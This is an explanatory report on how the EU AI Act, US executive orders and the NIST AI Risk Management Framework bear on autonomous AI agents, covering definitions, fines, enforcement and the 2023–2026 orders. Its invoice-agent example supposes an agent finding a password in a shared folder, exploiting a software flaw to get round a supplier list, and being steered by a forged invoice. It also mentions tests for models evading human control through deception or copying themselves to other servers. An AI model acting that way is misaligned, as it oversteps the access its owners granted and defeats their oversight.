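# How the EU AI Act, US executive orders on AI and the NIST AI Risk Management Framework govern AI risk, and whether they constrain autonomous systems

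## What the three instruments are and what counts as an autonomous system

The EU AI Act, the US executive orders on artificial intelligence (AI) and the NIST AI Risk Management Framework are instruments through which public authorities in Europe and the United States try to manage the risks of AI. The AI Act is binding law across the European Union. An executive order is an instruction from the US president to federal agencies. The AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) is voluntary guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Department of Commerce. An autonomous system, or agent, is an AI system that plans and takes a series of actions through software tools with little human direction between steps. European legislators and NIST both finished their texts before companies began to deploy such systems at scale.

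### The three instruments

The European Parliament and the Council of member-state ministers adopted the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) as Regulation 2024/1689 on 13 June 2024. Its stated purpose is to improve how the EU's internal market works and promote the uptake of trustworthy AI. It belongs to the EU's tradition of product-safety law, so its duties fall on the companies and public bodies that build, sell or use AI. The first draft did not cover the large models behind today's chatbots and agents. Legislators added them after generative AI had spread, according to the legal commentary *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*. In 2026 another EU regulation, the Omnibus, amended the Act and delayed its rules for high-risk systems.

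"The US executive order on AI" usually means *Executive Order 14110* (2023), which President Joe Biden signed on 30 October 2023. President Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025 through Executive Order 14148, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of the US Congress. The 2023 order gave federal agencies eight guiding principles, beginning with the safety and security of AI, and a long list of tasks with deadlines. Its definition of "agency" excluded independent regulators such as the Federal Trade Commission, which limited its reach even within government.

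Trump has since issued several AI orders. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) on a science programme called the Genesis Mission lists those from 2025, whose subjects include American AI dominance, education, exports and "woke AI" in government. The one most relevant to advanced models is the White House's *Executive Order 14409* (2026), which Trump signed on 2 June 2026. Like the 2023 order, it consists of instructions to agencies. Its central scheme lets developers voluntarily give the government early access to their most capable models. The Congressional Research Service sees an apparent shift across these orders from AI safety, in the sense of building human values into systems, towards security against threats such as cyberattacks.

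In a further order on 29 September 2026, Trump directed federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", or "SI" (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). The change applies to official communications, websites, reports and policy documents but does not alter existing laws (Free Press Journal, *'Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence'*, 2026). He also gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition (Stanciuc, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*, 2026). That period ended on 28 November. On 6 December some agencies were still writing "AI", and Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, described continuing confusion about what the new term means. AI developers typically use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities, but in a federal document it may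 now refer to an ordinary chatbot.

The September order is separate from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which has the same date. The Accord is a voluntary agreement between Trump and six AI companies on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). It gives no instructions to agencies.

NIST published the AI RMF on 26 January 2023. Congress had called for it in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, as the law firm Morrison Foerster noted in *NIST Releases Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2023). NIST spent 18 months on the framework and, by its own count, received about 400 sets of formal comments from more than 240 organisations. It is meant for organisations of any size and in any sector that design, develop, deploy or use AI systems. The first part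 covers how to think about AI risk and what makes a system trustworthy. The second sets out four functions: govern (assign responsibilities and set policy), map (work out the context and what could go wrong), measure (assess the risks) and manage (act on them).

NIST is also revising version 1.0 of the framework, according to its *AI Risk Management Framework* page, and in April 2026 it released a concept note for a companion guide on AI in critical infrastructure. The revision is partly political, since the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 asked NIST to remove references to misinformation and to diversity and equity. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026) includes this request.

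The American instruments are linked. In his 2023 order, Biden asked for a generative AI companion to the AI RMF within 270 days, and NIST released one on 26 July 2024, the 270th day. Trump revoked the order six months later, but the companion is still on NIST's website.

### Systems, models, providers and deployers

The AI Act has the most developed vocabulary of the three. The European Commission's *Article 3* page lists the article's 68 definitions, and most questions about agents depend on a handful of them.

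The EU AI Act defines an *AI system* as a machine-based system that operates with "varying levels of autonomy", may adapt after its release, and infers from its inputs how to produce outputs. These outputs, such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, can influence "physical or virtual environments". Legislators chose a broad definition because they wanted it to be close to the work of international organisations and flexible enough for a fast-moving field, as *Recital 12* in the Act's explanatory preamble explains. The Omnibus did not change this wording, as the consolidated text of July 2026 in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* confirms.

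US federal law defines AI similarly, but two differences matter for agents. The statute on which the 2023 order relied defines AI as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions "for a given set of human-defined objectives". This definition doesn't mention autonomy, and it requires people to define the objectives, whereas the European text covers "explicit or implicit objectives" without requiring that a person set them. An agent that breaks a task into its own sub-goals probably satisfies both definitions, since a person still set the overall task, but it fits the European one more clearly. Because the American definition is in a statute, it remained in force after the order's revocation in 2025 and the renaming in 2026.

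A *general-purpose AI model* is a model that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that developers can build into many products. A model is one component of a system. In a chatbot, for example, the model is the language model that generates replies, and the system is the whole chatbot, including its interface, stored conversations and connections to other software. The European Commission's text excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. This exclusion is significant for agents because a developer can connect a model to tools and let it act long before selling it.

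The Act assigns duties by role. A *provider* develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts the system into service under its own name, whether or not it charges. A *deployer* uses an AI system under its own authority, except in a personal, non-professional activity such as booking a holiday. Suppose a software company builds an invoice-processing agent on another firm's language model and sells the agent to a furniture maker. The other firm is the provider of the model, the software company is the provider of the system, and the furniture maker is the deployer. A company that builds and uses everything itself can hold all three roles.

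### How agents fit the AI Act

The Act contains no category called "agent". Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, describe this as a deliberate choice: legislators regulated AI systems by what they do, so that the law would not need a new definition each time engineers changed their designs. For practical purposes they identify an agent by five traits:

- It breaks a goal into smaller tasks and decides their order.
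- It calls on external tools such as databases, web browsers and code interpreters.
- It carries out intermediate steps without asking a person to approve each one.
- It changes things outside itself, for example by sending an email or making a payment.
- It checks the results of its actions and adjusts its plan.

Tool use most clearly separates an agent from a language model that only writes text. The third trait is a matter of degree, ranging from an agent that needs a person to confirm every action to one that runs a long sequence of actions alone. Nannini and colleagues use "full autonomy" for the latter. They exclude systems that change their own goals or field of use without outside control, which they regard as science fiction.

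The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, an entry on its help site for the Act, acknowledges that people use the term "AI agent" inconsistently and that it has no legal definition. It concludes that the Act's existing definitions of system and model are "sufficient to cover AI agents", because an agent typically contains a general-purpose AI model and usually has some form of interface, which makes the whole an AI system. The rules for both therefore apply. Agents are subject to the Act's bans on harmful manipulation and on exploiting people's vulnerabilities, and to its transparency rules when they deal with people or generate content. An agent whose intended use falls into a high-risk category will face further requirements. The Commission can also consider a model's autonomy and tool use when deciding whether to designate it as posing systemic risk, the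 Act's term for large-scale risk from the most capable models.

This reading of the definitions is sound, and agents do not escape the Act just because it doesn't use the word. Whether the Act's requirements suit agents is a separate and harder question, on which the European Commission calls its own considerations "only preliminary". The Commission adds that its AI Office, which enforces the rules for general-purpose models, is monitoring the field and has sought contractors to help evaluate the safety and security of agents. In April 2026, Nannini and colleagues quoted the word "preliminary" and found no AI Office guidance specific to agents or autonomous tool use. The Commission's entry now includes the later dates for the high-risk rules but still describes its considerations as preliminary. Nannini and colleagues also cite The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI governance,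 which judged that the technical standards that will turn the Act's requirements into specifications "will likely fail to fully address risks from agents".

The June 2026 order mentions agents once. In its fourth section, Trump directs the Attorney General to prioritise cases against anyone who uses AI to break into computers, including by "employing AI agents to unlawfully access data". Here the agent is a tool that a criminal uses. The order has no provision for an agent that enters someone else's system while working on a lawful task, with no criminal directing it.

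### Autonomy, capability and authority

Autonomy is how far a system acts without step-by-step direction. Capability is what it can do, and authority is the accounts and permissions someone has given it. Discussions of "more powerful" agents often merge the three.

The furniture maker's invoice agent illustrates the difference. Nannini and colleagues describe this type of finance agent as one that connects to accounting software and the bank, extracts data from invoices, checks the invoices against purchase orders, routes them for approval and triggers payment. Suppose a clerk approves each payment and the agent's account can pay only suppliers on an approved list.

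Now the company tells the clerk to stop approving payments one by one and to review them every Friday instead. Only the agent's autonomy has changed, since it still has the same model, account and abilities. But a mistaken payment now leaves the bank before anyone sees it, and by Friday the agent may have repeated the mistake two hundred times.

If the clerk instead keeps approving every payment but the software company swaps in a stronger model, capability rises while the other two stay the same. The agent misreads fewer invoices. It may also be able to write working programs or find a flaw in the accounting software, though the job didn't require these abilities and nobody asked for them.

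An agent's authority can change without any new technology. A manager, tired of adding new suppliers by hand, gives the original agent an administrator's password so it can add them itself. The model is the same and the clerk still approves each payment. A forged invoice used to fail because its sender was not on the list of approved suppliers. Now it can lead the agent to add the sender, and the clerk then sees a routine payment to an approved supplier.

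The separation is not perfect, since an agent may be able to reach more than the company has granted it. A capable agent might find a password in a shared folder, or use the flaw in the accounting software to get around the supplier list. For this reason, Nannini and colleagues argue that limits on an agent's privileges should be enforced outside the language model. A bank account that rejects payments to strangers limits the agent more firmly than a written instruction not to make them.

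The official definitions treat autonomy, capability and authority unevenly. The Act's definition of an AI system includes autonomy but sets no threshold, so it covers both a system that acts alone for a week and one that asks before every click. Capability gets the most attention. The 2023 order defined a "dual-use foundation model" as a large model that performs well at dangerous tasks, one of which was evading human control through deception. The June 2026 order's category of "covered frontier model" depends on a model's advanced cyber capabilities, and the Act's concept of systemic risk rests on "high-impact capabilities". None of these definitions includes authority. The Commission comes closest, since it is willing to consider tool use when it designates a model, but it judges the model in general, without knowing which passwords a particular business will give it.

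All three instruments address people and organisations. Under the AI Act, a provider or deployer is a person, a company or a public body. The executive orders instruct officials, and NIST advises organisations. An agent has no duties under any of them and cannot pay a fine. They can limit what a machine does only indirectly, through someone who is able to prevent a harmful action and has an enforced duty to try. In the invoice example, several parties could each help prevent the harm. The model's developer and the software company determine what the agent can do, and the furniture maker decides how closely to watch it and which accounts it can use. Whether the three instruments constrain autonomous systems depends on which of these parties has such a duty, and on whether anyone enforces it before the payment goes through.

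## Legal force: who is bound and what happens on a breach

A company has most reason to restrain an agent when a rule applies to it, requires something definite, is expensive to break and is likely to last. These conditions give four tests of legal force:

- Addressee: whom does the instrument bind?
- Duty: what must they do?
- Sanction: what happens if they don't do it?
- Durability: who can undo the instrument, and how quickly?

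| Test | EU AI Act | US executive orders | NIST AI RMF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addressee | Companies and public bodies that build, sell or use AI, including foreign ones that serve the EU | Federal agencies | Nobody |
| Duty | Varies with the use of the system or the capability of the model | Tasks that the president assigns, often with deadlines | None, only suggested practices |
| Sanction | Fines of up to 7% of worldwide turnover, and orders to correct, withdraw or recall | No fines; the president can overrule or dismiss officials | None of its own |
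| Durability | Parliament and Council must pass an amendment, which took eight months in 2025–26 | A president can revoke an order in a day | NIST can revise or withdraw it |

Of the three, only the AI Act both imposes duties on companies and penalises them for breaches. But it has proved less durable than it looked, because legislators postponed its main rules a few days before the first were due to apply.

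### How the AI Act reaches companies

The Act is an EU regulation, so the same text applies in every member state without national parliaments having to turn it into local law, as they would with an EU directive. National governments still appoint the authorities that enforce most of the Act, and they write the detailed rules on penalties within the Act's ceilings.

The Act also covers companies outside Europe. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up version of the amended Act, shows that Article 2 covers anyone who places an AI system or a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever their offices are. The article also covers providers and deployers abroad if their system's output is for use in the EU. If a recruitment agency in Chicago has an AI agent rank candidates for an employer in Munich, the agency is a deployer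 under the Act even if it has never opened a European office.

The Act exempts systems for purely military, defence or national security purposes, and systems whose sole purpose is scientific research. It also exempts work done before a product reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. This limit could matter a good deal for a developer that tests an unreleased agent on the live internet.

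EU rules are hard to enforce against foreign companies. European inspectors can enter business premises only inside the EU, and a company with no European assets could refuse to pay a fine. The EU's main leverage is access to its market, which has little effect on a developer that doesn't want European customers.

### The fines

Article 99 has three ceilings. For large companies, the higher of the two figures applies in each case:

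- €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover for using AI in a way that the Act prohibits
- €15 million or 3% for most other breaches, including breaches of the high-risk and transparency rules
- €7.5 million or 1% for giving authorities incorrect, incomplete or misleading information

Under Article 101, the Commission can fine providers of general-purpose models up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher, if they intentionally or negligently broke the rules.

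A developer with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion that refuses to let the Commission examine its model could be fined up to €600 million, or about eleven days of sales, because the ceiling is 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If the same company engaged in a prohibited practice, the ceiling would be €1.4 billion. It could be fined up to €200 million for giving a national authority a misleading answer about one of its AI systems, but up to €600 million for giving the Commission a misleading answer about its model, because Article 101 sets the same ceiling for all breaches.

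The percentage exceeds the flat €15 million once turnover passes €500 million. Below that, the flat amount would be a heavy fine for smaller firms, so Article 99 caps fines for small and medium-sized enterprises at the lower of the two figures. A software company with a turnover of €20 million could therefore be fined at most €600,000 for breaching the high-risk rules. The Omnibus extended this relief, except for prohibited practices, to "small mid-caps", a new category that Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes as firms with fewer than 750 staff and limits on turnover or assets. Article 101 has no equivalent, so a small company that develops a general-purpose model can still be fined up to €15 million.

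These are maximums, and actual fines may be far lower. Authorities must consider how serious the breach was, how long it lasted, whether the company acted deliberately, whether it reported the problem itself, and what it did to limit the harm. The Court of Justice of the European Union can cancel, reduce or increase fines that the Commission imposes.

### Powers to inspect, restrict and recall

Because a fine comes after the harm, the powers to inspect a company and to stop a product come closer to restraining an agent. For general-purpose models, only the Commission has these powers, which it exercises through its AI Office.

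Under Article 91, the Commission can demand the documents that a provider has to keep and any other information it needs to judge compliance. Article 92 lets it evaluate the model if this information isn't enough, or to investigate a systemic risk, in particular after an alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists. It can appoint outside experts and ask for access through the model's programming interface or to its source code. Under Article 93, the Commission can request that a provider comply with its duties, reduce a risk about which an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern", or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider that ignores a request risks the 3% fine. Before the Commission makes a request, the AI Office can hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider, and the Commission can make any commitments that a provider of a systemic-risk model offers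 there legally binding.

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can carry out a recall by switching the model off for every customer. But if it has published the model's weights (the numbers that make the model work), a recall order to the developer can't stop people from running copies they have already downloaded.

National authorities used to be mainly responsible for whole AI systems. They can require a provider to correct, withdraw or recall a system that breaks the rules, normally within 15 working days. They can also order changes to a high-risk system that meets every requirement but still endangers health, safety or fundamental rights. This power is useful for agents, which may fail in ways the requirements don't cover.

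The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) moved some of this work to the AI Office. The office is now solely responsible for most systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, also developed the underlying model. It also supervises AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. Exceptions include AI in regulated products, critical infrastructure and some systems from financial institutions.

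Under the change, when a leading AI developer sells an agent that runs on its own model, the AI Office in Brussels supervises both. A software company built the invoice agent on another company's model, so a national authority supervises the agent and the AI Office supervises the model. If the agent misbehaves and it's unclear why, the two authorities will have to find the cause together.

For the systems it supervises, the AI Office can enter premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and seal rooms during an inspection. It can order a company to keep data and to give access to a system. It can also impose a daily penalty of up to 5% of average daily turnover until the company cooperates. For the developer with a turnover of €20 billion, this would be up to about €2.7 million a day.

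### What applies now and what waits

The Act takes effect in stages, and the Omnibus moved several of them. These rules already apply:

- Since 2 February 2025: the definitions and the original list of prohibited practices.
- Since 2 August 2025: the duties of providers of general-purpose models.
- Since 2 August 2026: the Commission's powers over those providers, including fines, and transparency duties such as telling people that they are dealing with an AI system.
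- Since 2 December 2026: new bans on AI that produces child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, and a duty to mark AI-generated content for providers whose systems were on the market before August 2026.

These dates are still to come:

- 2 August 2027: providers of general-purpose models that were on the market before August 2025 must comply.
- 2 December 2027: the rules begin for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those for recruitment or credit scoring.
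- 2 August 2028: the rules begin for high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices and toys.
- 2 August 2030: older high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply.

For a year after August 2025, model providers had duties that the Commission could not yet enforce. The Commission can now enforce those duties on the provider of the model an agent runs on, but an agent that screens job applicants will not have to meet any high-risk requirements for another year.

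The high-risk rules also have a large exception. If a system is on the market before the rules for it take effect, they apply to it only once its design changes significantly. Under the Omnibus, one unit lawfully sold before that date is enough to exempt later units of the same type and model. A recruitment agent that goes on sale in November 2027 could therefore stay outside the high-risk rules until its design changes significantly, unless it is intended for public authorities. Few companies leave an agent unchanged for long, and replacing its underlying model may well count as a significant change, but the text is unclear on this.

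### Why legislators delayed the high-risk rules

The Act describes what a high-risk system must achieve in broad terms, such as an "appropriate" level of accuracy. Technical standards are supposed to turn these requirements into specifications that engineers can build and test against. In May 2023, the Commission asked Europe's two main standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write them. Slides from the Council of the EU give the original deadline as April 2025 and a later one as August 2026, the month the rules were due to begin. Even if the standards bodies had met the later deadline, companies would have had no time to apply the standards before the rules began.

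The European Parliament and Council gave this as a main reason for the delay. They also pointed to missing guidance and to member states' slowness in setting up their authorities. The preamble to their *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) describes a compliance burden "heavier than expected". The law firm Loyens & Loeff adds that the extensions leave the substance of the risk-based rules unchanged.

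The European Commission's original proposal, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (November 2025), would have tied the start of the high-risk rules to the availability of standards. Legislators preferred fixed dates. Linklaters' *Omnibus Agreement* (2026) reports that they reached a deal on 7 May 2026, after one failed attempt, and gave the Commission no power to change the deadlines. The amendments came into force on 27 July, six days before the first high-risk rules would have applied.

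The most obvious objection to the delay is that people whom an AI system ranks for a job or a loan must wait sixteen months longer for the Act's safeguards. In April 2026 the news site Tech Policy Press published an article titled *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*. The exception for older systems makes this worse, because every system launched during the delay can qualify for it.

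Critics can also point to the Act's existing remedy for late standards, Article 41, which lets the Commission write its own "common specifications" if the standards bodies miss their deadline and no standard is likely within a reasonable time. But the Commission would have needed much of the same expertise to write them, and the preamble lists common specifications among the things that were late.

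Linklaters calls the delay welcome, and some delay was hard to avoid. In August 2026 the Commission had not yet approved a single standard, and some countries were not ready to enforce the rules. The longer exception for older systems is harder to defend. Legislators moved the cut-off for exempting these systems along with the start date, though they could have delayed the start and kept the cut-off at August 2026.

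### Where the standards stand

A standard has special legal weight only if it is a *harmonised standard*. A European standards body writes it at the Commission's request, the Commission checks it against the Act, and the EU's Official Journal then publishes a reference to it. After that, a provider that follows the standard has a "presumption of conformity", which means authorities must assume that its system meets the requirements the standard covers unless they can show otherwise. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes the Commission's check as substantive, so publication by CEN and CENELEC is not enough.

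One standard, EN 18286, has completed the process. It covers quality management, meaning the procedures a provider uses to keep its development and testing under control. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced it as the first standard in support of the Act. The standards bodies adopted it on 12 July 2026, and the reference appeared in the Official Journal on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

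The standards most directly relevant to what an agent does were further behind. In May, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) and *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) were both still drafts out for consultation. The first part of the trustworthiness framework covers logging, and investigators would use logs to reconstruct what an agent did overnight.

To publish standards faster, the standards bodies decided in October 2025 that a draft could skip its final vote if the consultation went well. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls this "exceptional and temporary". When a draft skips the vote, comments from the consultation aren't addressed until the next version. If an expert points out that a draft logging standard doesn't work for agents, companies may still get a presumption of conformity by following the uncorrected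 text.

Finishing the standards quickly would also not ensure that they cover agents. *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents* (Gardhouse and Oueslati, 2026) argues that the Act falls short on agents in practice. It calls on the Commission to make sure that the standards address agents explicitly, beginning with human oversight, the handling of personal data, and accuracy in tasks with no single correct answer. The postponement gives the standards bodies time to do this, and it would be easier to justify if they did.

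The Omnibus added the term "Agentic AI" to the Act in a new annex. The term appears under "emerging AI technologies" in a list of codes that independent testing bodies use to state which kinds of system they want to assess. The code may help the EU find testers who understand agents, but it imposes no duty on anyone who builds or uses them.

### What an executive order can do

If an agency misses a deadline in an executive order, the president can press it, overrule it or dismiss its head, but nobody pays a fine. Orders usually end with a clause stating that they create no rights outsiders can enforce in court. So if an AI agent damaged a company's systems, the company could not sue an agency for failing to carry out an order on AI safety.

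Executive orders can still affect companies indirectly. A president can tell agencies to use the powers Congress has given them over private business. Agencies also buy a great deal of software and can require suppliers to meet conditions. In both cases a statute or contract binds the company, and the order only directs how officials use it.

The executive orders' main weakness is that they may not last. The 2023 order lasted less than fifteen months, and its successors have different aims. Controls on agents can take years to design and build into products, so a company that expects the policy to change with the next president has good reason to delay them.

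### How voluntary guidance acquires force

On its own, the AI RMF binds no one, imposes no duties and sets no penalties. But others can attach duties and consequences to it, and they do so in several ways.

The simplest way to make the AI RMF legally binding is through a contract. A hospital that buys an AI system can require the seller to follow the framework and to prove it with documents. If the seller doesn't, it has broken the contract, and the hospital can refuse to pay or claim damages. Government procurement works the same way on a larger scale. A contract binds only its parties, and only to what it says. A clause that requires a supplier to "align with" the framework is hard to enforce, because the framework leaves most choices to the organisation using it. A clause requiring human approval of every payment above a certain amount would restrain an agent much more.

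Public promises can also become binding, because the US Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers. A developer that claims in its advertising to follow the AI RMF but ignores it may be deceiving consumers, even though the framework is voluntary.

State legislatures can go further. Under the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026, a company can avoid liability if it discovers a violation through its own internal review and substantially complies with NIST's generative AI companion to the AI RMF, or with another recognised framework. This protection has limited value because the Act's prohibitions are narrow. Most apply to systems that someone develops or uses with the intention of causing a particular harm, such as encouraging self-harm or crime. Cases where an agent enters another company's network by mistake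 would rarely involve such an intention.

Colorado's legislature first tried a stronger version in its 2024 law on high-risk AI, which required many deployers to run a risk-management programme and made the AI RMF a benchmark for whether the programme was reasonable. Companies that followed the framework and corrected their own violations could use this as a defence. Legislators postponed the law from February to June 2026 and then moved to replace it with a narrower one, so a company that had adopted the AI RMF mainly for Colorado's defence would have gained little from it.

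California's SB 53, in effect since 1 January 2026, is the most relevant of the three to advanced models. It requires large developers of frontier models to publish a safety framework and explain how they incorporate national and international standards and industry best practice. It doesn't require them to adopt the AI RMF, but NIST's work is an obvious source for the explanation. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, including when a developer fails to follow its own published framework. This gives the law real force, but because developers choose much of the framework's content, it also gives them a reason to draft cautiously, since vague commitments are harder to break.

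Finally, courts may use the AI RMF in deciding whether a company took reasonable care. In negligence cases, they often look at what others in the industry do. A person harmed by an agent could argue that a careful company would have followed well-known government guidance, and the company could argue that it did.

A court could reject either argument. In the *T. J. Hooper* case of 1932, a US appeals court held tug owners responsible for barges lost in a storm because their two tugs had no working radios and the crews had missed the weather warnings. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the court reasoned that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. By the same reasoning, a company that completed every step in the AI RMF could still lose if it gave an agent an administrator's password for no good reason.

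### Why the AI RMF does not count as compliance in Europe

None of this helps a company prove that it complies with the AI Act. The Act presumes that a system conforms mainly when it follows harmonised standards or, where there are none, the Commission's common specifications. Certain European cybersecurity certificates have a similar effect for the Act's cybersecurity requirements. The AI RMF doesn't qualify as any of these, because no European body wrote it at the Commission's request, the Commission hasn't checked it against the Act, and the Official Journal has published no reference to it.

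The EU's codes of practice for general-purpose models have a lower status than harmonised standards. Providers can rely on the codes to demonstrate compliance until there is a harmonised standard, but the Omnibus preamble states that they "do not grant a presumption of conformity". Foreign guidance is unlikely to have more legal weight than the EU's own codes.

The AI RMF also differs from the AI Act in content. It helps an organisation decide which risks it is willing to accept, while the Act requires providers of high-risk systems to meet standards that legislators set to protect other people. A company could follow the AI RMF carefully, accept a certain error rate, and still breach the Act.

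An organisation that has used the AI RMF should already have a list of its AI systems, the people responsible for each one, and records of tests and failures. It will need much of this for the AI Act as well. Harmonised standards are also optional, so a provider can use any other method that meets the legal requirements. It then has to show that the method works, because it doesn't get the presumption of conformity that comes with following the standards.

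### When layers help

Each part of this mixture of law, presidential orders and guidance helps only if it adds a duty that the others lack or supplies content that makes an existing duty workable. People often call the mixture "layered governance", which suggests that if one part fails, the others still provide protection, but covering the same subject is not enough to do that.

The AI Act, harmonised standards and NIST guidance will work together reasonably well for an AI recruitment agent that goes on sale in the EU in 2028. The Act will require the agent's provider to manage risks and keep logs, and an authority can act if the provider does nothing. Harmonised standards, if they are ready, will explain how to meet these requirements. Where the standards contain little about agents, the provider can borrow testing methods from NIST.

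The high-risk rules will not apply to the furniture maker's invoice agent, even after December 2027, because paying suppliers is not one of the Act's high-risk uses. The executive orders address federal agencies. The AI RMF would encourage the company to consider what could go wrong before it stopped having a clerk approve each payment, but the company can ignore this advice. None of the three instruments requires anybody to keep the clerk's approval step or to limit the agent's access to the bank account. The provider of the underlying model may have duties about systemic risk, but it doesn't know what access this customer has given the agent.

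Overlapping frameworks can also give false comfort. A board told that its agents "align with NIST" and that the company is "preparing for the AI Act" may believe that two independent checks are in place. If both statements rest on the same internal questionnaire, there is only one check, and the company performs it on itself.

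## The US executive orders from 2023 to 2026

Ballotpedia's *Executive Order* (2025) explains that every executive order cites the authority on which the president relies. That authority must come from the Constitution or a statute. In 1952, during the Korean War, President Harry Truman ordered his Secretary of Commerce to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The steel companies sued, and the Supreme Court ruled for them because neither Congress nor the Constitution had given Truman that power.

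Congress has passed no general law on AI safety, so a president who wants to compel AI developers to act must use a power that Congress granted for another purpose. Biden did this in 2023, while Trump has mostly asked developers to cooperate.

### How Biden used older statutes to reach developers

Biden's main tool was the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 so that the government could direct industry towards military needs. Presidents' best-known use of the act is to make factories fill government orders first. It also lets the government demand information from companies about the country's industrial capacity, and anyone who wilfully refuses risks a fine of up to $10,000 or up to a year in prison.

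In section 4.2 of the 2023 order, Biden told the Secretary of Commerce to start using this second power within 90 days. The text that the White House published covers companies that were developing dual-use foundation models or showed an intent to do so, with a threshold for training compute to decide at first which models counted. These companies had to report on three subjects for as long as the order lasted:

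- Training: what they were training or planning to train, and how they protected the process against sophisticated attackers.
- Model weights: who owned and held them, and how the company guarded them.
- Safety tests: the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour, and what the company had done in response.

Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report where the clusters were and how much computing power they had.

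NIST was supposed to write guidance on red-team tests. Until it did, companies had to report to the government the results of any tests they had run on a model's ability to help with biological weapons, find exploitable software flaws, use software or tools to influence events, and copy or spread itself. The last two come closest to the risks of autonomous systems. If a developer had found in 2024 that its agent could copy itself to another company's server, it would have had to tell the government. But this interim rule did not require companies to run these tests, so a developer that had not tested for self-copying had nothing to report about it.

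Section 4.2 also gave the Secretary no power to delay a release or order a repair. Officials who read an alarming report could have warned other agencies, asked Congress for a law or looked for authority in another statute. The reporting requirement was therefore a weak constraint on an agent, though it could make officials aware of dangers that they might otherwise have missed.

Critics, many of them Republicans, objected that Biden was stretching a law about wartime production to regulate software. The objection had some merit. The government regularly uses the act to survey industries such as shipbuilding, but a continuing demand for safety-test results looks more like supervision than a survey. However, the act's power to collect information is broad, and the order framed the reports as a matter of national defence. No court had settled the question by the time Trump revoked the order.

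Biden relied on a different statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, to cover foreign customers of American cloud companies. It lets a president regulate dealings with foreigners during a declared national emergency, and President Barack Obama had declared one over foreign cyberattacks in 2015. Because developers abroad can rent advanced chips over the internet instead of owning them, Biden told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring cloud companies to report foreigners who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. Foreign resellers of American cloud services would have to check each foreign customer's identity and keep records such as the means of payment and the internet addresses used. The idea of identity checks came partly from an order Trump had signed on the last full day of his first term.

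Biden also used federal funding to influence private organisations. He told agencies that fund biological research to require laboratories, as a condition of funding, to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that follow a screening framework.

Section 4.3 would have made parts of the AI RMF compulsory. Biden told the Department of Homeland Security to incorporate the framework into safety guidelines for critical infrastructure, such as power grids and water systems. Agencies with authority over those sectors were to take steps to mandate all or part of the guidelines within 240 days of their completion. An electricity company that let an AI agent adjust its network might then have been legally required to follow NIST's advice.

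### What agencies finished before the revocation

| Measure | What agencies did | What they left unfinished |
|---|---|---|
| Reports from developers | Commerce was demanding them by January 2024 | A permanent rule, which Commerce proposed in September 2024 |
| Foreign cloud customers | Commerce proposed a rule in January 2024 | The final rule |
| Critical infrastructure | Homeland Security published guidelines in April 2024 | A mandate to follow them |
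| Guidance on misuse of powerful models | NIST published drafts in July 2024 and January 2025 | The final version |
| Generative AI companion to the AI RMF | NIST released it in July 2024 | Nothing |
| Federal agencies' own use of AI | The White House budget office issued two memos in 2024 | Nothing, but Trump had both replaced |

Agencies completed most of the work under the 2023 order that they could do alone, such as guidance and internal memos, but Trump revoked the order before they could finish lasting rules for companies. To bind private companies with a new regulation, a US agency normally has to publish a proposal, collect public comments and answer the important ones, which often takes more than a year.

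The proposed rule of September 2024 would have required developers above the compute threshold to report every quarter. Commerce did not finish it, so the reporting duty had little to support it once the order was revoked. A final rule would have kept the duty in force, and the Trump administration would probably have needed a second round of rulemaking to remove it.

### Revocation and replacement

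On his first day back in office, Trump revoked the 2023 order and dozens of other Biden orders through Order 14148. This ended the instructions to agencies but did not erase what agencies had already produced. Three days later Trump signed Order 14179, in which he told officials to review everything agencies had done under the 2023 order and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with his policy. MeriTalk's *White House aims for AI action plan within 6 months* describes this as a mechanism to purge those actions from federal agencies. The action plan in the article's title appeared in July 2025.

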